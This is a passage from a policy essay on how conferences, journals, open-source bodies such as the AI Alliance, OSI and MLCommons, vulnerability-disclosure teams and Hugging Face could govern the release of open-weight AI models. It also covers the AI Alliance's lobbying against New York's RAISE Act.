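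The organisers could instead set conditions on what authors do before they submit, as they already do in other areas. Authors who experiment on people must follow their institution's approval procedures, and authors who find a security flaw must follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. NeurIPS could similarly refuse papers on large open models unless an outside body had tested the models before release. This would put pressure on university researchers who need the publication, but less on IFM or TII, which can attract attention to a flagship model without a conference.

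### Training and reputation

Defenders argue that these rules work slowly, by teaching researchers what their field expects. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) makes this case for checklists, which may matter most to people writing their first papers, even if nobody enforces them. Students who have to answer the safeguards question every year learn that publishing weights needs to be justified, and some of them will later run the teams at Ai2 or IFM.

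The rules may also have influenced institutions. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford said the NeurIPS process helped prompt their own ethics reviews. Stanford's review is better timed than a conference's because researchers must complete it before they receive certain university grants.

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises NeurIPS for moving the discussion of social impact into a long checklist that few readers see, which the paper says encourages researchers to treat ethics as bureaucracy. It recommends giving authors an extra page for a required ethics statement and showing them good examples from earlier years.

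Reputation is a more serious problem for this defence, because researchers currently admire open releases. The paper on Ai2's first OLMo model won an award at the 2024 ACL meeting. A team that withheld its weights for safety reasons would lose downloads, citations and goodwill, and some colleagues would suspect it of hiding poor results. Peer pressure will restrain releases only if researchers come to respect a well-documented decision to withhold weights.

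### What life-science journals do differently

Editors of life-science journals have dealt with hazardous findings for much longer. In 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals agreed that they might alter or refuse a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air. An American government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals held the papers for months. The board reversed its advice after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

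Leaving out details has worked at least once. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. The papers left out its genetic sequence because no antidote was known. Doctors learned of the discovery without the sequence reaching people who wanted to make the toxin.

Journals, like conferences, can reject a paper only for a competitor to publish it. *Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected a Canadian team's paper on rebuilding the horsepox virus. *PLOS ONE* published it in 2018 after its committee on hazardous research approved it.

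But these editors could delay dangerous information or take part of it out because much of it was in the manuscript, which they received before the public did. Machine learning conferences lack this advantage with open models, because most of the danger is in the weights, which the developer uploads to Hugging Face without involving a conference. Cutting a paragraph from the Olmo 3 report, for example, would not change the model.

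Preprints have weakened editors' control over what gets published in biology too, so bioRxiv, the field's main preprint server, screens submissions for material that could endanger public health before posting them. For an open model, the site that hosts the weights would have to do the equivalent check.

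## Could open-source AI organisations coordinate releases?

Most open models reach conferences too late to be delayed, but universities, nonprofits and companies also meet in organisations that promote open software and open AI. They already use these organisations to agree on licences, tests and shared datasets, so a rule on releases would not need a new forum. The main candidates are the AI Alliance, the Linux Foundation, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), MLCommons and the Partnership on AI. None of them is known to require members to test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights, and the AI Alliance has campaigned against a law that would have required large developers to assess such risks.

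### Members, money and votes

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023. It lists EPFL and ETH Zurich, the universities behind Apertus, among its founders, along with Hugging Face and the other bodies above except OSI. IFM's parent university, MBZUAI, also appears to have joined at the start. It is unclear whether Ai2, EleutherAI or TII is a member.

In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) split into a charity, which runs research and open-source projects, and a trade association, which lobbies. IBM and Meta were to provide the co-chairs of both boards. ETH Zurich and MLCommons have seats on the charity's board, while the association's other founding directors came from two companies. An April 2026 copy of the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed ETH Zurich's representative as "to be announced", so ETH Zurich may not have used its seat much.

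Joining the charity is free, but members must contribute staff time or other resources to at least one project or working group. Companies pay between $1,250 and $75,000 a year to join the association, according to the AI Alliance's fee list. A university can therefore join the charity without paying for lobbying.

The AI Alliance's boards decide which projects it runs or supports, but they have no say over what members release on their own. Under its governance rules, taking part does not restrict anyone's use or sale of a technology. The rules also bar confidential information from every project, discussion and event, partly to avoid breaking competition law. If ETH Zurich found that an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon, it could not share the details with other members at an Alliance meeting.

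| Body | Noncommercial developers involved | Main source of money | Who decides | Output that bears on releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | ETH Zurich, EPFL | Companies' dues and members' contributions | Two boards co-chaired by IBM and Meta | Rules for its own projects |
| Linux Foundation | Unclear | Companies' dues | Boards on which the largest payers have seats | Model Openness Framework |
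| OSI | Several had models reviewed | Donors and sponsors | Its board | Open Source AI Definition |
| MLCommons | Unclear | Companies' dues | Working groups and a board | AILuminate safety benchmark |
| Partnership on AI | Ai2 joined in 2017 | Companies and foundations | Its board, after consulting working groups | Guidance on releasing models |

Companies provide much of the money in all five, and many of these companies, like those that donate chips, profit when good models are free.

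### Guidance and tests

The Partnership on AI has come closest to setting a norm on withholding weights. Large technology companies founded it in 2016 to work with charities and academics, and in October 2023 it published guidance on releasing models. The recommended precautions depend on how capable a model is and how the developer plans to release it. The guidance advises developers of the most advanced models to start with a restricted, staged release, and to consider publishing the weights only once they are confident they can manage the risks.

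The guidance would restrain few noncommercial developers, though. It reserves this advice for models that significantly advance the state of the art, which K2 Horizon does not. It is also voluntary, and members that ignore it face no known penalty. In 2024 the Partnership published further recommendations on open models, which suit open releases better because they assign some of the work to hosting sites and to people who adapt a model.

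MLCommons, best known for measuring the speed of AI chips, introduced the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The study of Olmo 3's refusals later used this benchmark. AILuminate contains about 24,000 prompts on 12 types of hazard, including weapons, child exploitation and suicide. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. It gives each model one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", mostly by comparing the model's rate of unsafe answers with that of reference models.

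At the launch, Ai2's OLMo was the only model with a "poor" grade. Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, said it was a research model that Ai2 had not designed with safety in mind. Ai2 has since done much more refusal training. There is no evidence that the grade caused this, but a public grade gives a nonprofit a reason to improve even if it has no customers to lose.

However, AILuminate tests only whether a model refuses. For open models, MLCommons could add a second grade, measured after its own staff had fine-tuned the model to stop refusing. MLCommons would need specialists to judge answers about weapons, but developers would not have to pay for separate tests, and the results would be comparable across models.

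### Standards that reward disclosure

The Linux Foundation and OSI have defined what counts as an open model. The Linux Foundation supports thousands of open-source projects, and its AI branch, LF AI & Data, publishes *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2025), which sets out three classes, each requiring everything in the class below it.

Class III, the lowest, requires a developer to publish the model's architecture, weights and basic documentation under open licences. Class II adds the code for training, testing and running the model, and some important datasets, according to LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell*. Class I, the highest, also requires the training data, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints. A developer that kept its late checkpoints private until outsiders had tested them could lose its Class I status in the meantime.

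OSI's Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, requires developers to release less data. They must publish the weights and code, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they don't have to publish data they cannot lawfully share. The definition does not allow any limits on how the system is used.

OSI compared existing models with the definition before adopting it. EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo met it, as did Amber, a model that MBZUAI helped develop. BigScience's BLOOM and TII's Falcon did not, because their developers had tried to prohibit harmful uses. OSI concluded that both would probably qualify if their developers changed the licences.

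The objection to such prohibitions is partly practical. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget (*A legal minefield*) that unfamiliar and unclear restrictions create legal risks that a real open-source licence does not. The Linux Foundation has written a permissive licence for models, OpenMDW, and announced that Nvidia would use version 1.1 for several model families, including Nemotron (Linux Foundation, 2026). Removing a licence's restrictions reduces safety very little, since criminals can ignore them anyway, but rewarding developers for publishing everything is a more serious problem.

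Neither standard requires anyone to publish a model, though. If Ai2 decided that its next model was too dangerous to release, withholding it would break no OSI rule. But Ai2 couldn't call the model open source, and it would lose recognition, which matters to a nonprofit whose purpose is openness.

LF AI & Data could use the same incentive for safety by requiring the results of dangerous-capability tests in a model's basic documentation, even for Class III, so that developers would have to run the tests to get any rating. This would fit the framework's principle that more disclosure is better, although the details of successful attacks would have to stay private. A developer could still publish a model with alarming results, but could no longer claim not to know about them.

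The definition of openness is also becoming less rigid. In June 2026 the G7's digital ministers published a framework that rejects a simple division of models into open and closed. If funders and governments accept partial openness, a university could withhold a model's weights, publish the rest and still receive credit for it.

### The campaign against the RAISE Act

The AI Alliance opposed the original version of New York's RAISE Act, including its ban on releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On 10 June 2025, two days before the bill passed, the Alliance (2025) wrote to the leaders of both legislative chambers on behalf of "model providers, developers, academic experts, and nonprofits". The trade association signed the letter.

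The Alliance called the bill's duties "unworkable" and predicted that the bill would effectively ban large open models in New York. It argued mainly that the developer of an open model cannot foresee or prevent everything that others do with it. It also warned that start-ups would lose access to free models, and said that computing power was a poor measure of risk because small models were becoming more capable.

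On 23 November, while Governor Hochul was deciding whether to sign the bill, the Alliance began to advertise against it. Field (2025), in the Verge report *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated from Meta's public advertising records that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000. The advertisements may have reached more than two million people. The Alliance titled them "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" and said the law would slow an industry that supported 400,000 high-tech jobs.

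Field named nine universities or engineering schools among the Alliance's members, including Cornell and New York University, and asked them whether they knew about the advertisements. Only Northeastern replied, and it had no comment by the time the article appeared, so it is unclear whether any of them approved of the campaign or knew about it. They may have belonged only to the charity, which is separate from the association that lobbies. Still, the Alliance had claimed to speak for academics, and none of the nine publicly disagreed when Field asked.

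More than 150 parents wrote to Hochul in December asking her to sign the bill unchanged. According to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*, she had reportedly proposed rewriting nearly all of it that week. The version she agreed to later that month dropped the ban, reduced the fines and gave developers more time to report incidents.

The Alliance's campaign probably wasn't decisive. It was small, large AI companies also opposed the bill, and a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was paying for advertisements against one of the bill's sponsors. Hochul could also copy much of the replacement from California. But the episode does show that the Alliance sides with opponents of AI safety regulation. Field reports that it had previously lobbied against an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, and President Biden's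 executive order on AI.

Some of the AI Alliance's objections were reasonable. On its campaign page, it objected to the duty to report unauthorised access to weights, which suits open models as poorly as California's version does. "Unreasonable risk" was also a vague test for a law with fines of up to $30 million. But the prediction of a ban was exaggerated. Companies above the bill's $100 million spending threshold could afford to test a model, and the bill would have let them publish it if the risk was reasonable.

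The Alliance's complaint about computing power also undermines its opposition to the bill's risk assessments. If training compute doesn't reveal a model's danger, developers need to test what the model can do. The campaign page even included the objection that the exemption for university research ignored "safety concerns that academic-produced models might pose". The Alliance could address that concern by asking its university members to test their models voluntarily, but it is not known to have done so.

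### Can defenders of openness agree on limits?

Noncommercial developers have good reasons to prefer these bodies to a government or the Frontier Model Forum. A university can join the AI Alliance's charity without paying a fee or owning a frontier model. Researchers already use MLCommons' tests and the Linux Foundation's software, and would be more likely to accept a technical rule from people who understand how open models work. Advice against a release would also be more convincing from a body with nothing to gain from keeping weights private.

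However, many of these organisations have taken a public position on limits. More than 200 of them, including EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The companies Nous Research, OpenAI and Google also signed it. Ai2, TII and IFM did not, though TII and IFM are Emirati and would have had little reason to sign a letter about American leadership.

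The letter's signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed "premature restrictions on open models" and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A check before release has to address harm that nobody has yet demonstrated outside a test. EleutherAI could still support such a check if a successful laboratory attack counted as demonstrated harm, but the letter doesn't define "demonstrated".

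The AI Alliance's association is more combative. On its 2026 membership page, the Alliance warns that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open models. Companies that pay dues to fight restrictions would probably object if the association adopted one. The charity has more freedom, but IBM and Meta also help run it.

Open-source organisations readily adopt safety measures that protect the people who download a model. Files in some older formats for storing weights could run hidden malicious code when a user opened them. Hugging Face developed a safer format, Safetensors, which is now widely used, and has since given it to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Switching was easy for developers and directly benefited their users. Agreeing to withhold weights is much harder, because users lose the model and the benefit goes to strangers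 whom it might have harmed.

Newer groups follow this pattern. Nvidia and more than 35 partners founded the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to build open tools for securing AI agents. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*, the alliance argues that broad limits on open models would leave defenders dependent on a few companies. Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation are members, but the published member list includes none of the noncommercial developers discussed here.

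The AI Alliance could set a stricter rule for one shared model without asking its members to accept limits on their own models. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* describes a plan to train a shared open model at sites in several countries, with each site keeping its own data and sending only weights to the others. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models together in a first trial that ended in September 2026. The Alliance hopes to begin a frontier-scale effort in summer 2027 or later, if it finds enough money and computing power.

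The Alliance normally uses the Apache 2.0 licence for models it manages, but its boards can make an exception if someone identifies a safety concern. The Alliance could therefore require a safety test before releasing the Tapestry model, although no such condition appears on the project page. The test would have to begin during training, because partners exchange weights as they go and have the right to build their own versions. By the end of training, several institutions would already hold a nearly finished copy.

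### How open-source developers handle software flaws

Open-source developers keep some information secret for safety. People who find a serious flaw in a program usually tell its maintainers privately and publish the details once a fix is ready. Linux distributors share reports of such flaws on a private mailing list, which allows at most 14 days of secrecy. The deadline reassures people who value openness that nobody can use security as an excuse to hide a flaw indefinitely.

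AI has strained this system, because models can now find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a joint response team with one confidential process for reporting and fixing flaws in important open-source software. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Members check a reported flaw in private, prepare a fix with the maintainers and agree on when to publish the details, according to InfoQ (2026). Companies that compete over AI models are therefore willing to coordinate when they disclose software flaws.

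Even this amount of control is contentious. On a security mailing list, the developer Eli Schwartz wrote that he had heard Akrites would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" for projects that fixed their software too slowly. Wheeler (2026) disputed this in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, replying that the announcement described sending fixes back to each project. Akrites plans to take over only where an important package has no active maintainer. Volunteers who worry about losing control over a bug fix are likely to resist a committee that can delay a whole model.

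The incentives also differ. A software maintainer wants to know about a flaw, and the secrecy ends when users can install the fix. A developer that learns its model can help make a weapon may have no quick fix. Retraining Olmo 3 32B's base model on filtered data, for example, would cost about $2.3 million in chip time, and if the retrained model still had the ability, the developer would have to keep the weights private permanently.

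A private reporting system would be more useful for models that are already public. If researchers at EPFL found a short prompt that made K2 Horizon explain how to produce a nerve agent, they could tell IFM and the cloud companies that host the model. The cloud companies would add filters before anyone published the finding, and IFM could correct the problem in its next model. Private copies would remain dangerous, but fewer people would learn how to exploit them.

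The Linux Foundation is better placed to run such a system than the AI Alliance, because Akrites already handles confidential reports and the Alliance forbids them. The system would also need money, since few universities could spare the staff. Companies have paid for similar work. The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in company grants for open-source security, and its Alpha-Omega fund provides Akrites's initial funding. Repairs can still lag far behind discovery. The chief executive of Endor Labs, a security company that helped found Akrites, said developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws confirmed in recent months.

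### What Hugging Face could refuse

Hugging Face can decline to distribute a model whose developer has made no commitments, which no members' forum can do. Huang (2026) reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Ai2, EleutherAI, the Swiss universities, TII and IFM all publish there.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit content such as malware, harassment and illegal material, and allow the company to remove or restrict anything that breaks them. It used this power after the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan in June 2022. He had trained the model, a version of EleutherAI's GPT-J, on posts from a notoriously racist internet forum. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

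That was a reaction to one offensive model, and Hugging Face is not known to require tests for dangerous capabilities before an upload. It also hosts many models with names that show someone has removed their refusals, so it evidently doesn't treat this as a violation in itself. A release rule would therefore be new, though the site already has some of the tools for one. It scans files for malware and lets developers make users apply for access, as the Swiss team did with Apertus.

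Hugging Face could not test 3 million models, but it would only need to check the few that could add to the danger. It might use the 10^24 FLOP threshold suggested for funders, holding models above it for outside testing and letting almost everything else through. It would have to rely on developers to report training compute honestly, although the number of weights would provide a rough check. Modified versions would be harder to catch, because fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights.

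Nvidia's pending purchase of Hugging Face complicates such a rule. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the site, subject to regulators' approval. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the platform would support open models "from every model builder" and would not require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also signed the July letter on open weights and, as a chip seller, has little commercial reason to refuse to host a capable model.

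Nvidia also publishes Nemotron models. If Hugging Face delayed K2 Horizon, which beat Nemotron 3 Ultra in IFM's tests, IFM could reasonably suspect Nvidia of obstructing a rival. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) expects competition authorities in the United States and Europe to examine the deal. They might require Hugging Face to treat all developers equally. A safety check would meet that requirement if an independent institute ran it and Nvidia's models also had to pass it.

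Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has worried about this kind of influence. According to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Giving one site a veto over open models would also concentrate power, which is another reason to leave the judgement to outside testers and let developers appeal.

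A developer that Hugging Face refused could still publish its model elsewhere. Alibaba runs a similar site called ModelScope, and Mistral released one of its early models through a file-sharing network with no central host. IFM could put its weights on a server in Abu Dhabi. Ai2 and the Swiss universities would probably comply rather than lose their usual audience, especially if the wait was only 30 days. A state institute determined to publish would lose some convenience and publicity, but anyone who wanted its model could still get it.
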